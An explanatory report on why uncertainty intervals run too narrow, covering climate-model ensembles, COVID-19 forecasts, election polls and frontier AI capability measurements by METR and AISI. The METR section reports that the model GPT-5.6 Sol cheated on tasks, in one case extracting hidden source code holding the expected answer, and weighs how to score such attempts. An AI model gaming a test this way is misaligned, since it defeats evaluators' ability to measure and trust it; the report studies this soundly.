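A research group can create a much larger ensemble by varying one model. Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014) quotes a project that ran several thousand versions of a UK Met Office model, with different settings for the atmosphere, the ocean and the sulphur cycle. This explores uncertainty about the settings far better than two dozen separate models could. But Knutti and colleagues point out that all the versions share the original model's structure, and therefore its structural errors.

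### The effective number of climate models

Climate scientists can't yet measure errors in projections for 2100, but they can measure how well models reproduce the present climate. Knutti and colleagues averaged the temperatures from different numbers of models and calculated the typical local error of each average. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and there was hardly any after ten. More than half of one model's error would remain however many similar models they averaged. If the errors were independent, averaging 22 models would leave only 1/√22, or 21%, of one model's error.

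If the errors of every pair of models have the same correlation r, averaging an unlimited number of models still leaves a fraction √r of a single model's typical error. If at least half of the error remains, r is at least 0.25, and 22 models are equivalent to at most about 3.5 independent ones.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations of 35 quantities, including temperature, rainfall, cloud and wind. They calculated the correlations between the models' error patterns and put them in a matrix. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of that matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each of 24 independent patterns:

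effective number = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

If the errors are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective number is 24. If the errors are identical, one eigenvalue is 24, the others are zero, and the effective number is 1.

| Treatment of the error common to all models | Method | Effective number of the 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Variation in correlations between places | About 9 |
| Removed | Eigenvalues | About 7.5 |
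| Kept | Eigenvalues | 3 to 4 |

Removing the common error means subtracting from each model's error the part that matches the average error of all the models. The two higher figures therefore measure how varied the remaining errors are. The figure of 3 to 4 is more relevant to whether agreement among the models is good evidence, because they can agree and still share an error.

Even an effective number of 3 to 4 overstates the benefit of averaging. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the eigenvalue formula gives an effective number of n/[1 + (n − 1)r²], but the effective number for the precision of an average is n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. At a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalue formula gives 3.6 for 24 models, but their average is only as precise as that of 1.9 independent models.

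Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models with significantly similar errors, and every pair came from the same centre or shared code. But leaving out six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. They estimate that one more model of the same kind would add only 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if all the models were independent. These estimates are based on the present climate, and models with similar errors there may not have similar errors in projected warming.

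Studies of model ancestry explain some of the similarity. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the temperature or rainfall patterns they produced. Models were very similar if they came from the same institution, shared an atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* found that the next generation matched observations better, but that most of the new models were closely tied to their predecessors. Agreement between a new generation and the old one is therefore only weak confirmation. The same caution applies to AI models from one developer, which also tend to share mistakes.

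Researchers have no agreed way to correct for the shared ancestry of climate models. They often use one simulation from each modelling centre, but Annan and Hargreaves (2017) find it unclear which models should count as separate. Pennell and Reichler's results suggest that using one simulation per centre would leave most of the dependence between models in place.

### Two readings of an ensemble

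How precise the average of 24 models is also depends on how the models relate to the truth. Annan and Hargreaves set out two possibilities. In the truth-centred reading, each model's result mᵢ is the truth T plus an error of its own:

mᵢ = T + eᵢ

In the exchangeable reading, the truth is like one more model. The models and the truth are all scattered around a common centre M:

mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + e_T

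If all the errors are independent and have variance σ², the average of n models misses the truth by an amount with variance

σ²/n in the truth-centred reading

σ²(1 + 1/n) in the exchangeable reading

The average of 24 models has a typical error of 0.20σ in the truth-centred reading and 1.02σ in the exchangeable one. Adding models steadily reduces this error only if the truth lies at their centre. In the exchangeable reading, each model misses the truth by eᵢ − e_T. Because e_T is the same for every model, any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the effective number of models never exceeds 2.

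The climate scientist James Annan gives a numerical example in julesandjames' *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010), a blog post about his study with Julia Hargreaves. For climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the CMIP3 models give a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.4°C in the truth-centred reading and 2.1 to 4.4°C in the exchangeable one. They differ in the same way as an interval for the median and an interval for the next value. With so few models, the ends of the wider interval depend on the most extreme ones, so Annan has more confidence in the exchangeable 70% interval of 2.3 to 4.3°C.

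The main evidence for the truth-centred reading is that averages perform well. Knutti and colleagues cite studies in which the average of several models matched the present climate better than any single model for most variables, and they list similar successes in seasonal forecasting, agriculture and health. But an average can do well even if the truth is far from the centre. For any n models with average m̄, and any observation O,

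(1/n) Σ(mᵢ − O)² = (1/n) Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² + (m̄ − O)²

The average squared error of the models equals their spread plus the squared error of their mean. So if the models differ at all, their mean has a smaller squared error than the models do on average.

A better test is how the error of the average changes as models are added. It should fall towards zero if the truth-centred reading is right, and towards 1/√2, or about 71%, of a single model's error if the exchangeable reading is right. Knutti and colleagues found that more than half of a single model's error remains, which is strong evidence against the truth-centred reading. If the remaining error is nearer half than 71%, the truth lies somewhat closer to the centre of the ensemble than a typical model does.

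Annan and Hargreaves found the same tendency in rank histograms for surface temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure. The histograms were nearly flat but slightly domed, so the spread was, if anything, too large. This seems to contradict Jewson and Hawkins, but the observations describe the present climate, which developers knew when they built and tuned their models. Annan says the results don't prove the projections are good, and Hargreaves (2011) agrees that tests on the modern climate leave that question open. Annan and Hargreaves also report a fairly good fit for the last ice age, a harder test because its climate was so different.

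The histograms are also based on less evidence than their many grid points suggest, because neighbouring places tend to have similar errors. Annan and Hargreaves first estimated the effective number of independent dimensions at 40 or 5, depending on the method. Their later estimates were 4.6 for temperature, 7.5 for rainfall and 3.4 for pressure. With so few independent values, the test could miss even a fairly large error in the ensemble's spread.

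Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) find neither reading satisfactory in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*. They object that the exchangeable reading ignores errors common to all models, such as those caused by a process that every model leaves out. In their framework, the variance of the truth around the centre is κ²σ², where κ is at least 1 and κ = 1 gives the exchangeable reading. Estimating κ for projections would require data from the future, so analysts have to choose it by judgement.

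### How the IPCC discounted model ranges

The IPCC has also relied on judgement. A chart in its 2007 report shows the spread of the models as one standard deviation either side of their average, which would cover 68% of a normal distribution. It also shows "likely" ranges, which have a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC's experts based these on simpler models and observations as well as the main models. The two nominal probabilities are nearly the same, but Jewson and Hawkins note that the "likely" ranges are wider than the spread of the models.

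The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) gave its projections of global warming by the end of the century less confidence than the spread of its models implied. It rated the interval containing the middle 90% of model projections as only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%.

If the models' 90% interval has a true probability of 66%, the true standard deviation must be about 1.7 times that of the models, assuming a normal distribution. This is because a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, while a 66% interval extends 0.954, and 1.645/0.954 is about 1.7. Jewson and Hawkins's correction gives the same result at a correlation of about 0.66. Because "likely" means at least 66%, the widening could be smaller.

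The IPCC applied the discount because the models' spread doesn't contain all the uncertainty, though it could not estimate the right discount from verified forecasts. AI evaluators who have tested only one scaffold or prompt can do the same by reporting the calculated interval and then stating a lower confidence that it covers performance in other setups.

### When a wider ensemble is worse

Adding a model that disagrees with the others can make an ensemble's spread too wide if that model is unrealistic. In CMIP6, the generation of models behind the IPCC's latest assessment, some models had a much higher climate sensitivity than other evidence supports. Blanusa and colleagues encountered the most extreme of these "hot models", CanESM5, when they used repeated runs of five models to project extremes of heat and rainfall. Its representation of cloud feedbacks made its sensitivity unrealistically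 high, and including it greatly increased the estimated uncertainty between models. They left it out of that estimate and say that the IPCC did something similar.

A single outlier can dominate the spread of a small ensemble. If a fifth model lies four standard deviations from the average of the other four, the group's standard deviation doubles. The wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but the extra width mostly reflects a fault in one model. More runs would not have helped, since the climate model CanESM5 already had 50.

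Blanusa and colleagues kept one model despite a strange drop in its temperature variability in West Africa, because the problem was regional and removing the model hardly changed the overall result.

A good match with the present climate is usually not enough to identify the models with the best projections. Knutti and colleagues ranked 22 CMIP3 models by how well they matched 37 observed quantities. The rainfall projections of the best models had a slightly smaller spread than those of all 22, mostly because small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation. Maps based on the best 11 models looked almost the same as maps based on a random 11.

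Excluding CanESM5 was better justified, because several kinds of evidence from outside the ensemble support the plausible range of climate sensitivity. Without such evidence, removing a model just because its results differ from the others' could make the range too narrow again. An AI evaluator who wants to exclude an outlying score likewise needs evidence of a fault, such as logs of truncated answers.

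## How epidemic forecasts and election polls understated uncertainty

Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths could check their intervals the next day, and pollsters can check theirs on election night. Researchers in both fields have compared thousands of published intervals with the outcomes and found that most types of interval were too narrow.

### Four causes of a narrow interval

The table separates four causes of understated uncertainty. A "member" is any of the items used to calculate an interval, such as a respondent in a poll, a poll in an average or a model in an ensemble.

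| Cause | What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few members | A small sample misses outcomes that a larger one would include | Add members |
| Shared error | All members err in the same direction | Measure past errors against outcomes, or add members that work differently |
| Omitted source of error | The calculation ignores something that affects the result | Estimate its size and include it |
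| Changed situation | The future differs from the past data behind the forecast | Update quickly, or widen the interval by judgement |

The causes can overlap. If every climate model leaves out the same process, the omission also produces a shared error. Adding more members of the same kind addresses only the first cause.

### Next-day deaths in March 2020

Early in the pandemic, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of daily COVID-19 deaths in each US state. The forecasts ran up to four months ahead and gave a 95% interval for each day. Speakers at White House press conferences mentioned them.

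*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts with Johns Hopkins University's death counts. If the intervals had been reliable, about 5% of states would have had counts outside them. The table shows the results for one-day-ahead forecasts.

| Date | Deaths below the interval | Deaths inside | Deaths above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 47% of states | 27% | 26% |
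| 31 March | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 1 April | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 2 April | 29% | 49% | 22% |

On average, the results for only a third of states fell inside the intervals. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation was about four and a half times what the intervals implied.

Fresher data did not make IHME's intervals for 1 April more reliable. They contained the outcome in 43% of states in forecasts made three days ahead, 37% at two days and 24% at one day. In the 25 states with more deaths than predicted on 31 March, the errors of the one-day and two-day forecasts were almost perfectly correlated, though a few large states could account for much of the correlation.

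Marchant and colleagues treated the model as a black box, so they measured the fault but did not establish its cause. The most likely cause is an omitted source of error. On the same day, the forecasts were too high for many states and too low for many others, which a single nationwide bias would not produce. The more common direction of error also reversed between Monday 30 March and Tuesday 31 March, which could happen if health departments reported weekend deaths late and the intervals did not allow for the delay.

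IHME revised the model in April. Next-day coverage rose to 74% on 4 April, 84% on 13 April and 100% on 17 April, but the intervals had become much wider and the central predictions were no more accurate. Marchant and colleagues doubted the intervals were still useful for planning. A major revision in early May narrowed them again, and next-day coverage fell to 45%. Coverage three days ahead was 23%, with deaths below the interval in 71% of states. That most misses were in the same direction points to a shared error.

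Other teams' forecasts were also inaccurate. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State, including IHME's, and found that only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the actual count.

### Combining dozens of epidemic models

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts in a standard format. By May 2022 it held forecasts from more than 90 teams and 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

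Each team submitted 23 quantiles, each a value that the outcome had a stated probability of falling below. From late July 2020, the Hub built its ensemble by taking the median of the models' values at each quantile. If three models gave intervals of 80 to 120, 100 to 140 and 150 to 190 deaths, the combined interval would be 100 to 140. Disagreement among members widens the forecast in a weather ensemble, but the width of the Hub's forecast came from the teams' own intervals. If most teams' intervals are too narrow, the ensemble's can be too.

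Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Two of the models came from the Hub itself. One was the ensemble, and the other was a simple baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week. To compare them, the researchers used a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses. For an interval from l to u with a nominal coverage of 1 − α, it is

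interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

Lower scores are better. A 95% interval of 40 to 60 deaths scores 20, its width, if it contains the outcome. If 65 people die, 5 above the upper limit, it scores 20 + 40 × 5, or 220. The researchers took a weighted average of the scores for intervals of several widths and divided it by the baseline's score.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Score relative to baseline |
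|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 93% | 0.63 |
| IHME-SEIR (a later IHME model) | 59% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR (lowest coverage) | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble scored only slightly better than the best single model, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. The ensemble was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Median coverage among the 26 models from outside the Hub was about 78%, and combining them recovered much of the missing coverage.

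The improvement would have been larger if the models' errors had been independent. The median of dozens of independent forecasts would have been so accurate that an interval of typical width around it would have contained nearly every outcome. If errors are normal and intervals are equally wide, a rise in coverage from 78% to 90% implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. At that correlation, combining any number of models reduces error no more than combining about two independent ones. The calculation is rough because the models' interval widths varied a great deal. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, likewise found that an ensemble needs more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that further models bring diminishing returns.

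For most models, coverage changed little between one and four weeks ahead, although error measured by the interval score was about 76% higher at four weeks. In forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead, coverage stayed steady or fell. The largest increases in the penalty came from predicting too few deaths, which suggests that the models did not allow enough for new rises in deaths.

The ensemble did worse when the trend changed quickly. Cramer and colleagues found that during severe waves in particular states, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, coverage was at least 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide.

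Deaths are easier to forecast than infections because they come later. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who helped to run the Hub, judged its death forecasts reliable up to four weeks ahead. Case forecasts were much less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that, for 24 teams, the coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

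Most models made the same error at these turning points, mainly because the situation had changed. New variants spread and people changed their behaviour, but only 7 of the 28 models in the deaths study explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Adding another model that extended recent trends would not have helped, because it would have missed the same turns. Australian forecasters had similar trouble with a different set of models. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, their ensemble tended to miss the start of waves and overshoot the peaks, though its intervals still contained the peaks in the published examples.

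Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasts only at turning points. A forecaster who predicted a surge every week would seem accurate during surges but be wrong the rest of the time. Cramer and colleagues chose unusually severe waves after they had happened, so even a reliable ensemble might have had less than 95% coverage during those waves. The consistent direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault than the low coverage alone.

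### What a poll's margin leaves out

Pollsters usually calculate the margin of error as if they had drawn a simple random sample of voters. The formula is the same as for a benchmark score, 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], where n is the number of respondents and p is the share who support a candidate. With 800 respondents and an even split, the margin is 3.5 points. This margin covers only the variation between random samples. It does not account for people the pollster could not reach or who refused to answer, misleading questions, or respondents who say they will vote but don't.

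Suppose an electorate is evenly divided, but 10% of one candidate's supporters answer a poll and only 9% of the other's do. The first candidate will average 52.6%, whether the poll has 800 respondents or 80,000. Pollsters try to correct such imbalances by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) points out that this works only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't.

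Researchers needed many polls and election results to measure how much error the polls' stated margins left out. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign, when voters' opinions had little time to change. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins implied.

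| Race | Typical error | Error expected from sampling alone | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average bias shared by a race's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President, by state | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

To estimate the shared part, the researchers used a hierarchical model. Poll i has nᵢ respondents and gives the Republican candidate a share yᵢ of the two-party vote, while v is the share in the final result:

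yᵢ ~ Normal(pᵢ, σᵢ²)

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = log[v/(1 − v)] + α + βtᵢ

σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τ²

The terms α and βtᵢ together represent the bias shared by all polls in the race, which can change with the poll's date tᵢ. The term τ² represents extra variation between polls, for instance because pollsters adjust their samples differently.

If the biases in Senate races are normally distributed, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. Averaging polls doesn't remove the bias they share, so the average of ten polls would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, compared with 0.6 if sampling were the only source of error. Even the average of an unlimited number of polls would be only about as accurate as the average of two polls with independent errors.

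Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shared bias. Polling organisations all have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, so an unexpected turnout affects all their polls. Supporters of the trailing candidate may also be less willing to answer. The errors favoured neither party across all the races, so averaging over many elections would have hidden the bias within each one.

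The stated margins were therefore too narrow because they left out a source of error, much of it shared across polls. The researchers recommend that pollsters widen their margins using the average errors of past elections. The bias matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether support is rising, because a constant bias cancels when one poll is subtracted from another.

### The 2016 presidential forecasts

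To win a US presidential election, a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins the state. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the chance of winning many states together. Shortly before the 2016 election, the Princeton Election Consortium, a forecasting site, gave Hillary Clinton a 98 to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85%. Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math* reports that Reuters gave her 90% and the website FiveThirtyEight about 70%.

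The 2016 forecasters mostly agreed about which states Hillary Clinton would win. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* found that Princeton called 46 states correctly, while FiveThirtyEight and almost every other forecaster called 45. The forecasters disagreed about how likely the polls were to be wrong in many states at once.

Suppose Clinton has an 80% chance of winning each of three states and loses the election only if she loses all three.

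| Correlation between the states' polling errors | Chance that Clinton loses all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 20% |

The polls and the odds in each state are the same in every row. Quartz reports that FiveThirtyEight allowed for errors common to several states and that Reuters did not.

Princeton's forecast did include a shared error, but a very small one. Its author, Sam Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, combined the state polls into a single number, the distance that every poll would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. Two days before the election it was 2.6 points in Clinton's favour. He then converted this lead into a probability:

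P(Clinton wins) = F(lead/σ)

σ is the assumed size of the shared error, and F is the cumulative probability of a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does. The table applies the formula to that lead and to a lead of 1.1 points, which Wang later gave as his election-eve figure.

| Assumed shared error (σ) | Lead of 2.6 points | Lead of 1.1 points |
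|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% | 94% |
| 1.1 points | 95% | 80% |
| 2 points | 86% | 69% |
| 5 points | 68% | 58% |

A forecaster could therefore get nearly any of the published probabilities from the same polls by changing only the assumed shared error. Wang acknowledged before the election that 1.1 points was a more reasonable value, but declined to change the calculation so late. In a later post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he put the actual shared error at about 2 points and called his assumption of less than 1 point a mistake.

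The assumption had some basis, because Wang had found an average error of only 0.6 points over the six previous presidential elections. But when a standard deviation is estimated from only six values, the upper end of its 95% interval is more than twice the estimate. The small sample of past elections was therefore part of the problem, and thousands more polls in 2016 would not have enlarged it.

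*Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) found much more polling bias in 2016 than in earlier presidential elections and attributed a sizeable part of the increase to the large number of undecided voters.

Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) recommended that forecasters show how their probabilities would change if all the polls were off by 2 or 4 points. In its example, Clinton leads a state by 3.5 points, and a 4-point error shared by all the polls cuts her chance of winning from 99% to 37% in one model and from 70% to 47% in a more cautious one.

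Making each state's forecast more uncertain is not enough if the correlations between states are wrong. In one of FiveThirtyEight's 2020 simulations, Joe Biden won every state except New Jersey, which is normally safe for Democrats. In the simulations where Trump won California, also normally safe for Democrats, he won the election only 60% of the time, though such a surprising win should have made him almost certain to win nationally. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) conjectures that the forecasters had added large independent errors to each state.

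FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning in 2016 and Princeton gave her 98 to 99%, so Trump's victory was roughly 14 to 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. The result is strong evidence against Princeton's forecast but only weak evidence for FiveThirtyEight's, since a 50% forecast would have done better than either. The 608 races are much better evidence of how far polls can be trusted.

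### Scores without a later true value

Researchers could measure coverage in these cases because they could compare every forecast with an outcome. Health authorities revised their death counts, and Cramer and colleagues left out 11 weekly counts that corrections had made negative. The counts were still accurate enough to show that a 95% interval with 59% coverage was too narrow.

Many capability scores are never checked against a known outcome. If an agent scores 63% on a coding benchmark, no later event reveals its true success rate on coding tasks in general. Results from new items or other evaluators are only further estimates, which may share a bias with the first. Unlike election polls, most surveys have the same problem, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, because people commission them to learn something that nobody knows.

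Typical polling errors were about twice as large as the stated margins implied, and the errors in IHME's first next-day forecasts were more than four times as large as its intervals implied. AI evaluators cannot use either figure to decide how much to widen the interval around a benchmark score.

Some capability claims can be checked later. For example, a company that chooses a coding agent for its benchmark score can count how many of its own bugs the agent fixes. But this gives the company only one outcome, compared with the 608 that the polling researchers had, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the count is complete.

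## Frontier capability claims that rest on few tasks, attempts or models

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can measure its effects in the world, so safety decisions depend on capability tests. The most relevant tests involve long, difficult tasks, such as a two-day software project or an attack on a company's network. These tasks are expensive to build and run, so evaluators have few of them and can afford few attempts at each.

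### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced a way to express a model's ability at software tasks as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs rather than how long the model works.

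METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Skilled contractors typically make about four timed attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

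Each AI model then makes several attempts at each task, usually six to eight. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success p to the task's human time t:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in a March note on its modelling assumptions. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6.

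| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Because the curve is so shallow, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, with the same β, its horizon would be about 17 hours.

To calculate a confidence interval, METR randomly samples task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each resampled dataset and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts.

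The choice of tasks matters more than the number of attempts at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right probability for every task. Extra attempts at the same tasks would therefore narrow the interval very little.

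### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The upper limit is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

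Five tasks alone give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model always solved three of them and always failed the other two, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would be 15 to 95%. The fitted curve narrows this interval by using results from shorter tasks, but only results from the long tasks can show whether the curve has the right shape at that length.

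Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, from 289 to 320 minutes, but its interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. The improvement did not last, because the next models solved many of the new tasks too. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6, released in February, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

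The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with its cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If the six were a random sample, this perfect record would be compatible with success on as few as 54% of similar tasks. It also doesn't show how long tasks would have to be before the model started to fail, so AISI's upper error bars are very large.

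METR's interval leaves out the error in the human task times. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In its March note, METR calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. The longest tasks are probably shorter than stated, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone has overestimated its length. A rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.6, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

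Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's November update to its evaluations in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer time horizons, but errors in the estimated task lengths would carry over into those horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that, on longer tasks, difficulty for AI will keep rising at the same rate with the time people need.

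### When the method matters more than the sample

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with no change in the data. Resampling could not have revealed this error, because the software applied the same penalty to every resampled dataset.

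The curve also makes an estimate about day-long tasks depend partly on occasional mistakes in tasks lasting a few minutes. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit those failures.

The next table compares METR's standard estimate for Opus 4.6 with the results of other reasonable analyses.

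| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8.4 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions for task families that METR had held out of the fit. The private-only estimate excludes 34 public tasks, and most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

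All five estimates fall within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, which supports METR's view that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. But the alternatives are all lower than the standard estimate, so the bottom of the interval deserves more weight than the top.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to handle cheating attempts affected the estimated time horizon more than sampling error did. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling such attempts.

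| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the interval under the standard rule spans a factor of eight. The 11,400-hour limit is more than five years of full-time work.

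The standard rule of counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get past the scoring program. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That judgement may well be right, but none of the intervals in the table measures its uncertainty.

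A wide interval can be good enough when every value in it supports the same decision. METR had earlier judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on previous models, and gave its time horizon as 75 to 350 minutes. If a horizon of 350 minutes would have led to the same judgement, METR had little reason to narrow the interval.

The kind of task can matter more than the scoring rule. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI and about 9 minutes from Google's. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark figures are projections and METR's human times come from people new to the task, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist. Still, it is a good reason not to read METR's interval as a forecast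 for everyday work inside a company.

### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals.

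| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

A single valid success is enough to prove that a model can complete this attack in this setup, but the setup limits the claim. AISI gave the model network access, told it to attack and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. No defenders were active, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

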